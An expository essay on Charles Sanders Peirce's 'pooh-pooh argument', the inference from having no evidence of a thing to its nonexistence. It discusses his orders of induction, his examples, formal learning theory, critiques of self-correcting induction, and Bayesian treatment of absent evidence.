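# Peirce's pooh-pooh argument and the dismissal of improbable catastrophes

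## What is the pooh-pooh argument?

The pooh-pooh argument is the inference from "I have no evidence of any such thing" to "there never was, is not and never will be any such thing". The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce gave it that name in 1903. He ranked it as the weakest form of sound inductive reasoning but held that nobody can do without it. People use it whenever they dismiss a possibility because they have never come across any sign of it, and they dismiss most conceivable possibilities this way, whether harmless or disastrous. Peirce only briefly addressed whether the argument is sensible when the possibility is a disaster.

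Peirce (1839–1914) founded the school of philosophy called pragmatism and did original work in logic, mathematics and the theory of signs. He earned his living as a scientist, working for more than thirty years at the U.S. Coast and Geodetic Survey, mostly on surveys and on measuring the shape of the earth. His only academic post was teaching logic at Johns Hopkins University, from 1879 to 1884. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he left about 80,000 unpublished handwritten pages. Much of what he wrote about the pooh-pooh argument is in these pages, some of it in rival drafts of the same passage, so his wording varies.

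The main text for the pooh-pooh argument is Peirce's *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), from a series he gave that autumn at the Lowell Institute in Boston. Kenneth Laine Ketner's study edition of the series, Peirce (2024), presents it as a mature statement of Peirce's views on scientific method.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Logicians before Peirce mostly sorted arguments into two classes, the necessary and the probable. Peirce split the second class into induction and abduction. An urn of coloured balls illustrates how these differ from each other and from deduction. If every ball in the urn is red, any handful drawn from it must be red. This is deduction, which here goes from a whole population to a sample. Induction goes from a sample to the population. Someone draws a random handful, finds that every ball in it is red, and concludes that the urn holds only red balls. In abduction,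 someone sees a handful of red balls, knows that the urn is full of red balls, and guesses that the handful came from that urn.

In his later work Peirce treated the three kinds of reasoning as stages of inquiry. A scientist guesses at a hypothesis (abduction), works out what else would have to be true if it were right (deduction), and checks whether those things are true (induction). By then Peirce no longer limited induction to drawing samples from an urn. In *Lowell Lecture VII* he defined it by its method. An inductive conclusion need not be true, or even nearly true, but it must come from a way of reasoning that will eventually lead a persistent reasoner to the truth. The pooh-pooh argument depends on this wider definition, because it takes no random sample and would hardly count as induction under the narrower one.

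### The three orders of induction

Peirce told his audience that there are three orders of induction, very unequal in strength and all indispensable. He called the first "Rudimentary Induction, or the Pooh-pooh argument". It has one premise and one conclusion:

- **Premise:** I have no evidence that any fact of a certain description exists.
- **Conclusion:** There never was, is not and never will be any such thing.

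The argument's conclusion covers all of history and the future, which is too broad for a premise about what one person happens to know on one day. Because the premise depends on what the speaker knows, it can be true for one person and false for another. A visitor who arrived in a village this morning can still assert the premise, but a villager who watched a crime there no longer can.

Peirce defended the argument by saying that truth is bound to come to light eventually, so someone who keeps reasoning this way will reach it, whatever mistakes they make first. He called this a very weak justification and said that he would not recommend the argument if people could do without it. The argument relies on what he called "merely negative information", the fact that no sign of a thing has turned up. People cannot do without it because they have no other kind of information on the great majority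 of subjects.

The second order is the argument from fulfilled predictions. An investigator adopts a hypothesis, derives from it something that nobody has yet checked, and then checks it. Peirce insisted on this sequence. He said that seeing how well a hypothesis fits facts already in hand is proper and useful work, but proves only the ingenuity of whoever did the fitting. He gave a theory some credit if the phenomena that first suggested it keep occurring, and more if it also yields successful predictions of an entirely different sort. His example was the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who noticed that the speed of light equals a certain constant from the study of electricity and guessed that light is an electromagnetic oscillation. This guess led to the prediction of radio waves (Peirce called them Hertzian waves) and then of the mechanical pressure of light, which had formed no part of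 the original idea. Peirce held in *Lowell Lecture VII* that even after successes like these, the investigator may conclude only that the theory is something very like the truth.

Statistical induction, the third order, produces a numerical estimate. The reasoner decides in advance what to count, counts it in a sample, and extends the proportion to the whole class with a margin of error calculated from probability theory. Peirce tried this on the decimal expansion of π, which mathematicians of his day had calculated to more than 700 digits. If the digits follow no pattern, about a tenth of them should be fives, so 350 digits should contain about 35. He put the odds at roughly 2 to 1 that the count would fall between 30 and 39, and 3 to 1 that it would fall between 29 and 41, and he counted 33.

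That example relies on a pooh-pooh argument. Peirce took the digits of π to be independent of one another because, he said, there is not the slightest reason to suppose that any law connects π with decimal notation. He inferred that no such law exists because he saw no sign of one. Even the strongest order of induction therefore depends on the weakest at the start, which supports his claim that the pooh-pooh argument is indispensable. But Peirce went on to count the fives, which could have shown that he was wrong, whereas most of the things that people dismiss are never tested.

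### The stranger and his grandmother

Peirce illustrates the proper use of the argument with an example in which someone introduces a man to him without warning. If Peirce knew that the man had married his own grandmother and then buried her alive, he might decline the acquaintance. But he has never heard the slightest suspicion of this and has "no time to investigate idle surmises", so he presumes that the man did neither.

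Nothing about the stranger prompted the accusation. Peirce made it up, and he could have made up any number of others just as lurid, with no more reason to believe one than another. He calls this kind of guess an idle surmise, and even a cautious person would be behaving strangely if they investigated it. An anonymous letter making the accusation would change the case because, although it might be malicious and false, it would give Peirce some evidence to consider.

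The example makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Everyone knows that very few men bury their grandmothers alive, and that a man who had done so would probably leave behind a missing woman and a lot of gossip. Anyone who presumes the stranger innocent is therefore relying on a rough statistic about people in general as well as on the absence of reports about this man. When nobody has any record of a kind of possibility, there is no such statistic, and the conclusion rests entirely on the absence of reports. Peirce did not separate the two cases, though his description of the argument fits only the second.

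### The blood of St. Januarius

Peirce's other example concerns people who keep using the argument after its premise no longer holds. He said he knew a great many men who seemed to have no other way of reasoning. If someone mentions the dried blood of St. Januarius, which worshippers in Naples say they see turn liquid, such a man will refuse to believe it because he has never experienced anything like it himself.

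The relic is a sealed glass vial in Naples. It holds a dark substance that believers take for the blood of a bishop martyred in 305, and on certain days of the year the substance turns from solid to liquid in front of a crowd. The first report dates from August 1389. Peirce answered the scoffer that Sir Humphry Davy, the English chemist, did experience the event, had every means of investigating it, and wrote a careful report that confirmed the usual story in greater detail. Peirce said that, given this report, a person is "bound to believe it" until he can bring some positive reason for disbelieving, and that the event's seeming to run against the ordinary course of nature is no reason at all.

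The pooh-pooh argument requires the premise that the scoffer has no evidence, but he substitutes the premise that he has not seen the thing himself. Other people's observations are also evidence, and so, one may add, is a worked-out account of how the thing could come about. Either counts as positive evidence, meaning evidence in favor of the thing, and Peirce's rule is that the argument "must disappear as soon as any positive evidence is forthcoming".

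His facts are less reliable than his logic. He gave no title or date for Davy's report, and it is not clear that Davy ever wrote one. Secondhand stories about Davy and the relic did circulate, including one that he went to see it every day and decided that nothing physical could account for it. F. Yeats-Brown, who had watched the liquefaction himself, wrote in The Spectator's *The Blood of St. Januarius* (1926) that there was some hearsay, but no proof, that the sight had turned Davy into a Roman Catholic.

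Better evidence existed, and some of it was already very old by 1903. In June 1751 the Royal Society in London heard William Watson's paper *The liquefaction of the blood of Januarius exactly imitated*, in which he claimed to have reproduced the miracle chemically in half an hour, with the vial standing before the Society's president in a cool room. *Mysteriously Liquefying Blood Relics in Italy*, an article of 2026, gives two natural explanations. The vial may hold a fat or similar substance that melts at around the temperature of a warm church, or a thixotropic gel, which turns liquid when shaken and sets again when left alone. The researchers who wrote it have made such a gel from iron chloride, chalk and a little salt, using methods available to a fourteenth-century craftsman. They now lean toward the melting explanation, partly because of a related relic, the blood of St. Lawrence at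 Amaseno. In 1996 one of them cooled that vial in iced water until the contents set, warmed it slowly, and saw them melt again at 29–30 °C. Nobody has yet done an equivalent test on the Naples vial. Di Gennaro Splendore (2025), in *Francesco De Ceglia, The Natural History of a Neapolitan Miracle*, a review of a history of the affair, writes that no imitation has fully matched the phenomenon and that the mystery remains unresolved.

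Peirce was right, with or without Davy, on the narrow point that the substance turns liquid. The chemists who suspect it contains a fat accept this as readily as the worshippers do, and a man who denied it because he had never seen it was wrong.

But "bound to believe it" seems too strong. Evidence that the substance liquefies doesn't show that it is blood, and evidence can also be unreliable. Investigators who weighed the relic in 1902 and 1904 recorded gains of up to 28 grams, a remarkable figure for about 30 millilitres of liquid. Eleven weighings on more precise balances between 1979 and 1983 did not confirm any significant change. Peirce seems to have taken a famous chemist's report on trust. The safer reading of his rule is that when there is positive evidence for a claim, we must examine it before dismissing it, though we may still disbelieve it afterwards.

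### From fallacy to crude induction

Peirce had not always considered the pooh-pooh argument sound. In an 1883 essay on probable inference, published at Johns Hopkins, he held that an inductive conclusion only estimates a ratio approximately. The pooh-pooh argument estimates no ratio, so his theory excluded it. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he said he had gone too far and had failed to see that the argument, although it "has little legitimate force", is by no means entirely fallacious and is indispensable to everyone. He also criticised an 1892 article for the opposite error of recognising only an inferior kind of induction. He thought such errors were unavoidable until he could classify all inductions.

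In a second sheet for *Lowell Lecture VIII*, Peirce recalls that the earlier essay "entirely denied the validity" of the argument, and says only that he now finds it, weak as it is, not entirely unjustifiable. This is fainter praise than "indispensable", but the two judgments are compatible, since a person may have to use a tool he does not much trust. A reader who sees only one of the sheets will misjudge how far Peirce had come to favor the argument.

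The threefold division was slightly older than the lectures. Chung-Ying Cheng's *A Note on Charles Peirce's Theory of Induction* lists it in papers from 1901, 1903 and about 1905. In the drafts of *A Neglected Argument* (1908), an essay on the reality of God, Peirce renamed the pooh-pooh argument "Crude Induction" and combined the other two orders as Gradual Induction, which makes a new estimate with every new instance. Crude induction has no estimate to revise, and his examples of it are that there are no such beings as fairies and no such events as miracles. The second example is odd after what he had told his Boston audience about Naples, though he may have meant it only to illustrate the form.

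Cheng equates crude induction with what textbooks call induction by simple enumeration, in which someone sees one white swan after another and concludes that all swans are white. Peirce thought this a poor description and blamed Francis Bacon for it. In the case of fairies, he wrote, the point is that there is no well-established instance of one. Nobody concludes that fairies don't exist by listing things that turned out not to be fairies. Peirce's version better describes how people dismiss things, because most dismissals don't involve a list.

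He also noticed that crude induction is the only kind of induction whose conclusion is strictly universal. In one draft he gave its form as "No S is P", where S and P stand for any two descriptions. Sampling leads to conclusions such as "about a tenth of S are P", and testing a theory well can lead to "the truth is very like this". These can be adjusted to fit a surprising observation, but one good counterexample refutes "No S is P". This happened toward the end of the eighteenth century to scientists' conviction that no stones fall from the sky.

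Peirce called this the argument's "undipped heel", after the one spot where Achilles was vulnerable. The conclusion that such things never happen is useful, but a single experience may refute it at any moment. If the conclusion is only that such things do not happen as a general rule, it survives an exception but is of little use to anyone who wants to know about the next case. Most people who dismiss a danger want the comfort of the strict claim, yet they tend to defend the looser one when pressed for reasons.

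### What it means to dismiss something

The word "dismiss" is also ambiguous. Someone who dismisses a possibility may believe it is false, give it a low probability, or spend no thought or money on it. The three happen to coincide in the case of the stranger. Peirce believes the man is innocent, would presumably call his guilt extremely unlikely, and does not hire a detective. His wording moves between the first and third meanings. "There never was, is not and never will be" states a belief, while having no time for idle surmises is about how to spend one's time.

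Any of the three can easily occur without the others. A woman who believes that her house will not burn down this year may still insure it without contradicting herself. A man may think it more likely than not that it will rain at his funeral, yet spend no time or money on the matter. What a person should do depends on what is at stake and how much time or money an inquiry or precaution would take, as well as on what she believes.

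Peirce would have objected to the middle sense. Followers of Pierre-Simon Laplace held that the premises of an induction make its conclusion probable according to the mathematics of chance. Peirce denied this in *Lowell Lecture VII*, arguing that the mathematics gives an inductive conclusion no determinate probability unless the reasoner adds an assumption that turns the argument into a deduction. A statistician adds such an assumption when she begins from a prior probability, a figure for how likely the thing was before any evidence came in. She may have good grounds for it, but then the number comes from those grounds and not from the pooh-pooh argument, which supports only the conclusion that there is no such thing. Anyone who says "there is no evidence for it, so the chance must be one in a million" has therefore taken the figure from some other source.

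"There is no evidence for it" and "it is known to be improbable" are different claims, though people use them interchangeably. Peirce insisted in *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903) that the doctrine of chances "by no means rests on mere ignorance" and that to apply it usefully one must positively know a number of things. Someone who buys a lottery ticket knowing that there are a million tickets, one prize and a fair draw can say how improbable it is that she will win. A patient who takes a drug that came on the market five years ago may wonder whether it does harm after thirty years of use. There is no evidence that it does, but there could hardly be any direct evidence yet, because nobody has taken it for that long. Both people might say they have no reason to expect the outcome, but only the ticket buyer knows its probability. The case of the stranger at the introduction is closer to the lottery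 than Peirce let on, which is partly why presuming the stranger's innocence feels so safe.

Doing nothing about a single idle surmise is a small decision, but people can also make it a policy to apply the pooh-pooh argument to every possibility for which there is no positive evidence, and to act on the result. We can call this policy the default. Nearly everyone follows it nearly all the time, mostly without noticing. Peirce's defence of the pooh-pooh argument is really a defence of the default, because he judged an induction by the habit it belongs to. In *Lowell Lecture VII*, he said that the purpose of induction is to form habits of thinking such that events will not surprise us. He thought that even the pooh-pooh argument was justified by that measure, though he illustrated it with a passenger whose steamship blows up on the fourth morning out.

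## In what sense does the rule correct itself?

Peirce defended the pooh-pooh argument on the ground that it corrects its own mistakes. A method corrects itself, in his sense, if someone who keeps using it eventually removes the errors it led her into. He held every kind of induction to this standard, partly because he had rejected a more popular justification. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill had taught that people may infer the unobserved from the observed because nature is uniform. Peirce denied this in *Lowell Lecture VII*, where he said that variety is the leading characteristic of nature, which has barely enough uniformity to keep things going with some regularity. Anyone who believes this can promise at most that a good reasoner will recover if tomorrow turns out to be unlike today.

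For the pooh-pooh argument, the defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People make inductions in order to form habits of thinking such that events do not surprise them.
2. Someone who uses the pooh-pooh argument properly gives up her "never" as soon as positive evidence turns up.
3. The truth is bound to come to light eventually.
4. So even if the argument leads her away from the truth for a while, she will reach it if she keeps reasoning this way.

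The second premise is an instruction, which people often disobey, as the scoffer at Naples did. The argument depends mostly on the third, which Peirce states in *Lowell Lecture VII* as though nobody would dispute it. It is easy to believe about a murder in a village but harder to believe about a particular monk's thoughts one afternoon in 1340. Even where the truth does come out, the premise puts no limit on how long that takes. Peirce conceded that the pooh-pooh argument meets his standard only "most imperfectly", because the unexpected "comes with a bang".

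### The steamship parable

He explained the bang with a first-person story. A man engages a stateroom on a steamship, buys a letter of credit for fifty thousand dollars and starts off determined to have a good time. On the way down the bay, his wife asks whether he isn't afraid that lightning will strike the house while they are gone. "Pooh-pooh," he says. She asks whether war might break out and Boston be bombarded, and then whether he might catch the Asiatic plague in the heart of Hungary and leave her there, unable to speak the language. He pooh-poohs both. On the morning of the fourth day there is a terrific explosion, and he finds himself floating in the middle of the Atlantic with the letter of credit safe in his breast pocket.

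He admits that his pooh-pooh argument broke down that time. But he reflects that it had eased his mind about a number of things that did not happen, and for three days even about the one that did. He decides that he had better be content with his lot.

According to *Lowell Lecture VII*, even the weakest sound induction saves a person from surprises "both positive and negative". A positive surprise is an event he did not anticipate, such as the explosion, and a negative surprise is a disaster he anticipated that never comes. If the aim is to have expectations that events bear out, a habit of expecting plague is a bad one, even though a man who expects it and stays healthy is mostly relieved. Peirce thought that the pooh-pooh argument keeps people from anticipating a thousand things that do not happen, which makes it easily the better rule for avoiding negative surprises.

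The count gives a shipwreck the same weight as a needless worry, which is why the rule handles catastrophes badly. The pooh-pooh argument also no longer applied to the dangers in the story, because there was already so much positive evidence of them. Steamship boilers had been exploding for most of the nineteenth century, and lightning had been striking houses for much longer. Like Peirce with the stranger, the passenger was relying on a rough sense that such things are rare.

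His wife never mentioned the ship, so he never considered an explosion, let alone dismissed it. The default mostly works like this in practice. People who follow it dismiss the dangers that somebody raises and, without noticing, ignore all the others.

### Handfuls, warnings and bangs

Peirce thought that the two stronger orders of induction do better than this, and the difference lies in how mistakes show up. In the sampling example from *Lowell Lecture VII*, someone draws handfuls of berries from a bag and finds that about a tenth are female. She concludes that either about a tenth of the whole bag is female or more experiments of the same kind will correct the ratio. The corrections also get smaller. After *n* berries, the next one can shift the proportion by at most 1/(*n* + 1), so the hundredth berry moves it by no more than one percentage point. The sampler already knew that her figure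 might be somewhat off, and a small shift does not upset any plans.

Prediction gives what Peirce called an early warning. Someone who keeps testing a theory's predictions will sometimes be wrong about it, but she is likely to see it begin to fail while she can still prepare. A ship's engineer who believes that a boiler is sound can predict that it will hold a certain pressure and test this in harbour. In *Inductive Reasoning*, another text of 1903, Peirce imagined an experimenter who gets the predicted result twenty times in a row, even though he chose the most surprising predictions he could. Peirce remarked that two to the twentieth power is more than a million, and that such an experimenter will be confident that he is on the right track. The arithmetic assumes that a false theory would have an even chance of passing each test.

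Someone who uses the pooh-pooh argument has no ratio to adjust and derives no predictions to check early. She concludes that an event will never happen, and she learns that this is false only when it happens to her, or when someone else encounters it first and tells her.

Mathematicians have since confirmed much of what Peirce claimed about sampling. In *A Neglected Argument* he wrote that, for any given degree of error, there will eventually be a last estimate that is so far wrong. *Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux* (2019) connects his view with the strong law of large numbers, a theorem that the French mathematician Émile Borel proved in 1909. Earlier versions of the law did not rule out that the average of a growing sample would keep straying from the true value now and then. Borel showed that, with probability one, the average eventually stops straying beyond any fixed margin.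 Peirce had compared this sort of certainty to our confidence that a perfect coin, tossed often enough, will eventually turn up heads.

Peirce was too confident when he went beyond random draws. *Inductive Reasoning* also contains what he called a theorem about an endless series of crosses and circles. He claimed that, whatever the arrangement, one can discover it as closely as one likes by examining enough of them from the beginning. But the examiner cannot know how many are enough. If a series opens with a million crosses before the first circle, someone who has examined 999,999 of them cannot distinguish it from a series with no circles. Likewise, a person who has never seen a sign of some disaster cannot know whether she has observed enough.

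### At most one change of mind

Formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, has an exact version of Peirce's promise. Researchers such as Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte ask whether a given method would reach the right answer in every course of events that the question allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), revised in June 2026, begins with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time and wants to know whether all of them are black. The bold method, which applies the pooh-pooh argument to non-black ravens, is to say yes after seeing a black raven and keep that answer until a raven of another colour appears.

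The proof that the rule works is short. Suppose the question is whether a certain event ever happens, and each year is recorded as 0 if it doesn't happen and 1 if it does. The reasoner answers "never" while the record shows only 0s, and "it happens" from the first 1 onward. There are two cases.

- The record never contains a 1. She says "never" from the start, she is right, and she never changes her mind.
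- The first 1 comes in year *t*. She is wrong for *t* − 1 years and changes her mind in year *t*. After that she is right for good, since nothing later can undo the fact that the event has happened.

Either way she settles on the truth after at most one change of mind. No method that always gets there can promise fewer.

Learning theorists count changes of mind to answer an objection that the philosopher Wesley Salmon pressed in 1991. If all that matters is reaching the truth in the long run, then any behaviour is acceptable in the short run. A reasoner could predict the event for the first ten thousand quiet years and still meet the standard, as long as she eventually reached the truth. Counting changes of mind rules her out. If she says "it will happen" before it has ever happened and the quiet continues, she must eventually switch to "never", because otherwise she would be wrong for ever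 in a world where the event never comes. But the event may come the year after she switches, which forces a second change. She will then have given up a true belief for a false one, which Konstantin Genin and Kelly call a regressive change of mind, and had to go back to it. The user of the pooh-pooh argument never makes a regressive change, because she gives up "never" only when it has turned out false.

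This does support Peirce, though he did not have the mathematics to show it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that an ornithologist who has seen only black ravens may say "no opinion yet" without doing any worse by this standard. Someone who keeps an open mind through two hundred quiet years and only then says "never" also changes her mind at most once, if moving from no opinion to an opinion does not count as a change. So the theorem gives a reason not to predict an event without evidence, but it does not give a reason to dismiss the event this year rather than leave the question open.

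### Why "some day" is safe from refutation

A single event would refute "never", but no number of quiet years can prove it, since the event may still come next year. The same event would prove "it will happen some day", which quiet years cannot refute for the same reason. In the vocabulary of learning theory, "never" is refutable but not verifiable, and "some day" is the reverse.

A persistent reasoner does better to make "never" her working answer, because if she is wrong, an event can show it. No observation can contradict someone who wrongly believes "some day", so she can hold that belief indefinitely. A prediction with a date, however, such as "it will happen by 2050", can be refuted as well as verified.

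Anyone who retreats from "never" to "not as a rule" loses this advantage, because the looser claim may not correct itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with the hypotheses that all but finitely many swans are white and that all but finitely many are black. Someone who adopts the first will never see evidence that contradicts it, because even if every swan he sees from then on is black, he can count each one as another exception. To be sure of reaching the truth, he needs a rule for when to switch hypotheses. The encyclopedia suggests switching once more than 70 per cent of the swans observed are the other colour, but few people who say "not as a rule" have chosen any such threshold.

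### What the theorem leaves out

The proof above assumed that if the event happens, the reasoner finds out. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, makes this assumption explicit by separating an easy raven problem from a hard one. In the easy problem, the inquirer assumes that she will eventually see a non-black raven if any exist. This is Peirce's premise that truth will come to light, applied only to ravens. In the hard problem, she does not assume this, and there may be a white raven that she never sees. Her observations would then be the same forever as in a world where every raven is black. Any method she uses must give the same answers in both worlds, so it fails in at least one of them.

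Less fanciful cases have the same structure as the hidden raven. A drug might slightly shorten the lives of the old people who take it, and their doctors might attribute every death to age. The claim that the drug never does harm would then be false, but no sudden, obvious counterexample would ever correct it.

Lin offers a partial rescue. The paper compares nine kinds of convergence, and only people who generalise from the ravens they have seen can achieve the best kind that the hard problem allows. That kind includes reaching the truth "almost everywhere", a phrase from topology, the mathematics of nearness. The worlds it leaves out need not be improbable, and observation cannot make them so. A woman who starts out thinking that a forever hidden white raven is half as likely as no white raven at all will still think so after seeing a million black ones, because those sightings were equally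 likely under both possibilities.

The theorem also applies only if the inquiry can continue. Lin points out that the endless run of data represents what a scientist would see if the inquiry continued, however far that might be, rather than what an immortal scientist would see. The passenger learns from the explosion, but he can use his corrected belief only if another ship picks him up.

The result also sets no limit on the wait. For any number of years, there is a possible record in which the first event comes later. Lin notes that even in the easy problem, it is mathematically impossible for any method to guarantee the right answer by a fixed date in every possible case. There is also no signal that the right answer has been reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses William James's phrase "no bell tolls" to make this point about science. Someone who has said "never" for a thousand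 years may be right, or the first event may come the next day.

The theorem limits how many times the reasoner changes her mind, and every change counts the same, however harmful the mistake. The steamship passenger changed his mind once, on the fourth morning, and no reliable method could have guaranteed him fewer changes, so by this measure his reasoning was faultless.

### Laudan's objection and Mayo's reply

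Philosophers have mostly criticized Peirce's claim that induction corrects itself. Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, quotes Nicholas Rescher as saying that no part of Peirce's philosophy of science has drawn more severe criticism, even from his most sympathetic commentators. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan stated his complaint in the title of *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis* (1981).

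His point was that correcting an error takes more than discovering it. A teacher who only crosses out wrong answers has not corrected them. In the strong version of the thesis, a self-correcting method leads the scientist from a refuted theory to one that is nearer the truth. In a weaker version, she has to think of the new theory herself, but the method gives her a sure way to tell whether it is nearer the truth than the old one. If Peirce established only that persistent testing eventually refutes false theories, he established neither version, and what he did establish is trivial. Mayo (2010) grants that this objection has force, because experimental evidence against a hypothesis does not by itself point to a replacement that is any less prone to error.

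Sampling avoids the objection, because the handful that shows the old ratio is wrong also supplies a new one. The pooh-pooh argument partly avoids it too. Its question has only two answers, so whatever refutes "never" establishes "it happens". But the man in the water now knows only that a ship like his can explode. He does not know how often such ships explode, why they do, or whether he should board the next one, and going back to the pooh-pooh argument will not help him find out.

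Mayo replies that the critics misread "in the long run" when they take it to mean that estimates approach the truth as the sample grows toward infinity. She locates self-correction in the individual test and the probability that, on these data, it would have exposed a mistake. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the results agree with it and the procedure would very probably have signalled an error had there been one. Her example is a person who weighs herself on ten stable, well-calibrated scales, all of which show next to no change. More weighings would bring the average closer to her true weight, but she does not need them to rule out a real gain, because ten good scales would hardly all miss one.

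A test of this kind can also supply what Laudan found missing. In an example that Mayo takes up, Peirce described a statistician who draws up a mortality table from census returns and discovers that the returns are false. Far more men give their age as 21 than as 20, although people elsewhere in the returns prefer round numbers. The likely reason is that youths under 21 want to pass for older. The statistician can then use the same returns to estimate how many of the men who gave their age as 21 are really 20, which leaves him with better figures than he started with.

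That seems a good answer to Laudan wherever people already know a fair amount about how errors arise, but it is less clear that it extends to all of science. Mayo says that the task reduces to showing that severe tests exist and let people learn reliably from error, and she left the full project to later work. As a reading of Peirce, her view fits his insistence that samples be random and that investigators decide beforehand what to count. It fits *Lowell Lecture VII* much less well, because Peirce says there that anyone who persists in induction must be led to the truth "at last", which is a claim about where the process ends. He probably believed both and saw no need to choose between them.

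The choice matters for the pooh-pooh argument because its user tests nothing. Someone who has never looked can say "I have no evidence of any such thing" as truthfully as someone who has searched for years. Mayo writes that a claim resting on such an argument has passed only "a highly unreliable error probe", and she takes Peirce to have excluded the argument from scientific induction. She also quotes him as calling it "as weak an inference as any that I would not positively condemn". He said little in its defense except that nobody can do without it and that its errors would eventually be corrected. Mayo sets aside the part of his theory that promises eventual correction.

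She does say, however, that finding no evidence against a claim is poor support for it unless there is some reason to think such evidence would probably have turned up if the claim were false. The passenger on the steamship had no such reason. If he had gone below on the first evening, listened to the boilers and heard nothing wrong, that would have been some evidence that they were safe, though how much would depend on how often boilers make a noise before they burst.

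## When is hearing nothing evidence that nothing is there?

A passenger who listens to a ship's boilers and hears nothing wrong can work out how much this should reassure him. He has to judge how likely an explosion seemed before he listened, and how likely a dangerous boiler is to make a noise he would notice. Bayes' rule combines these two judgments.

### Bayes's rule and the detection probability

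Bayes's rule turns a prior probability into a posterior probability, the one a person should hold after making an observation. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of a card player who glimpses her neighbour's card and sees only that it is red. Before the glimpse, the chance that it was the ace of hearts was 1/52. Half the cards in the pack are red, so the chance is now 1/52 divided by 1/2, or 1/26.

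The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and an observation changes the odds like this:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if the claim is true ÷ chance of the observation if it is false)

The odds that the card is the ace of hearts start at 1 to 51. If it is that ace, it is certain to be red, and if it is one of the other 51 cards, the chance of red is 25/51. Dividing 1 by 25/51 and multiplying by the starting odds gives odds of 1 to 25, which is again a probability of 1/26.

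Now let the observation be silence. Call the detection probability *d*. This is the chance that a sign would have reached us by now if the thing were real. Call the chance of a false signal *f*, meaning the chance that an apparent sign would have reached us even if the thing were not real. Silence then has a probability of 1 − *d* if the thing is real and 1 − *f* if it is not, so:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

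If there are no false signals, *f* is zero and silence multiplies the odds by 1 − *d*. A prior probability *p* then becomes *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

Suppose someone gives a danger a prior of 1%. If the danger were real and she would have had a 90% chance of seeing a sign of it, then seeing none multiplies the odds by 0.1, from 1:99 to 1:990, or a probability of about 0.1%. If her chance of seeing a sign would have been only 5%, seeing none multiplies the odds by 0.95, and the probability falls only to 0.95%. The table adds two more detection probabilities and a second person, whose prior is 50%.

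| Chance that a sign would have reached us | A prior of 1% becomes | A prior of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.95% | 48.7% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50% | 33.3% |
| 9 in 10 | 0.10% | 9.1% |
| 99 in 100 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

In the top row, the first person is about 99% sure there is no danger after considering the silence, but she was 99% sure before. The second person heard the same silence and still thinks the odds are close to even. For most possibilities people dismiss, nobody has looked very hard, and there is no strong reason to think a sign would have appeared without a search. Much of the confidence in a typical dismissal therefore comes from the prior rather than the silence.

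It is also easy to count the silence twice. Someone may choose a prior of 1% because she has never heard of such a thing happening, and then lower it for the same reason. Peirce's complaint that induction yields no determinate probability applies to the prior, not to the multiplier. Two people with very different priors can still agree that a given silence should cut the odds to a tenth of what they were. Estimates from a long run of quiet years need further assumptions, and the calculation assumes that somebody would be there to notice the silence in either case.

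Silence is weaker evidence that an event hasn't happened if false reports of it are common. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, mention that Der Spiegel put an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, while he was still alive. One such error hardly weakens the inference from silence. But suppose there were a 90% chance of hearing about an event if it had happened. If false reports appeared half the time when it hadn't, silence would multiply the odds of the event by 0.2 instead of 0.1. If reports were equally likely whether or not the event had happened, silence would leave the odds unchanged.

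### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Donald Rumsfeld, the U.S. defence secretary, used this motto in June 2002 about the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it against people who concluded that there is no intelligent life elsewhere because nobody has found any. Stephens shows that the motto is usually wrong. If a sign is more likely when the thing is real than when it is not, then *d* is greater than *f*, so 1 − *d* is less than 1 − *f*, and silence must lower the odds that the thing is real, though the drop may be very small. How much the inspectors' failure should have lowered the odds that Iraq had weapons depended on how likely the inspectors were to find them if they existed.

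Stephens gives the example of a man in a cabin who looks for bear tracks in the snow and finds none. The clean snow is evidence that no bear has been by. But if he is staying with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks, the snow would be clean whether or not a bear had come, so it is no longer evidence either way. He has to consider everything he knows about how a sign might have gone missing.

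Silence can even be evidence that something is there, if its presence makes silence more likely, but people claim this more often than it happens. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage on the West Coast was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought saboteurs were waiting for the right moment. But with no saboteurs there would be no sabotage either, so its absence could not make their presence more likely. At most, Warren could have argued that disciplined saboteurs were certain to wait, in which case the lack of sabotage was not evidence either way.

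The motto applies to someone who never looked. If nobody has checked whether a drug has side effects, Stephens says, the lack of reports is not even slight evidence that it has none. He limits his model to people who have searched. That seems a little too strict, since people often get news without looking for it, and the lack of news can be evidence if a sign would have reached them anyway. The motto also applies to small clinical trials. A trial that finds no significant difference between a drug and a placebo may have had little chance of detecting a real difference.

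### When the argument from ignorance is sound

The argument from ignorance, which logic textbooks list as a fallacy, is a close relative of the pooh-pooh argument. John Locke coined the name in 1690, but *On Arguments from Ignorance* (Hinton, 2018) points out that he meant the debater's tactic of telling an opponent to accept a proof or produce a better one. In the modern sense, to argue from ignorance is to conclude that a claim is true because nobody has proved it false, or false because nobody has proved it true. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) illustrates the problem with two arguments that share the same flaw: nobody has proved that God does not exist, so God exists; and nobody has proved that God exists, so God does not exist.

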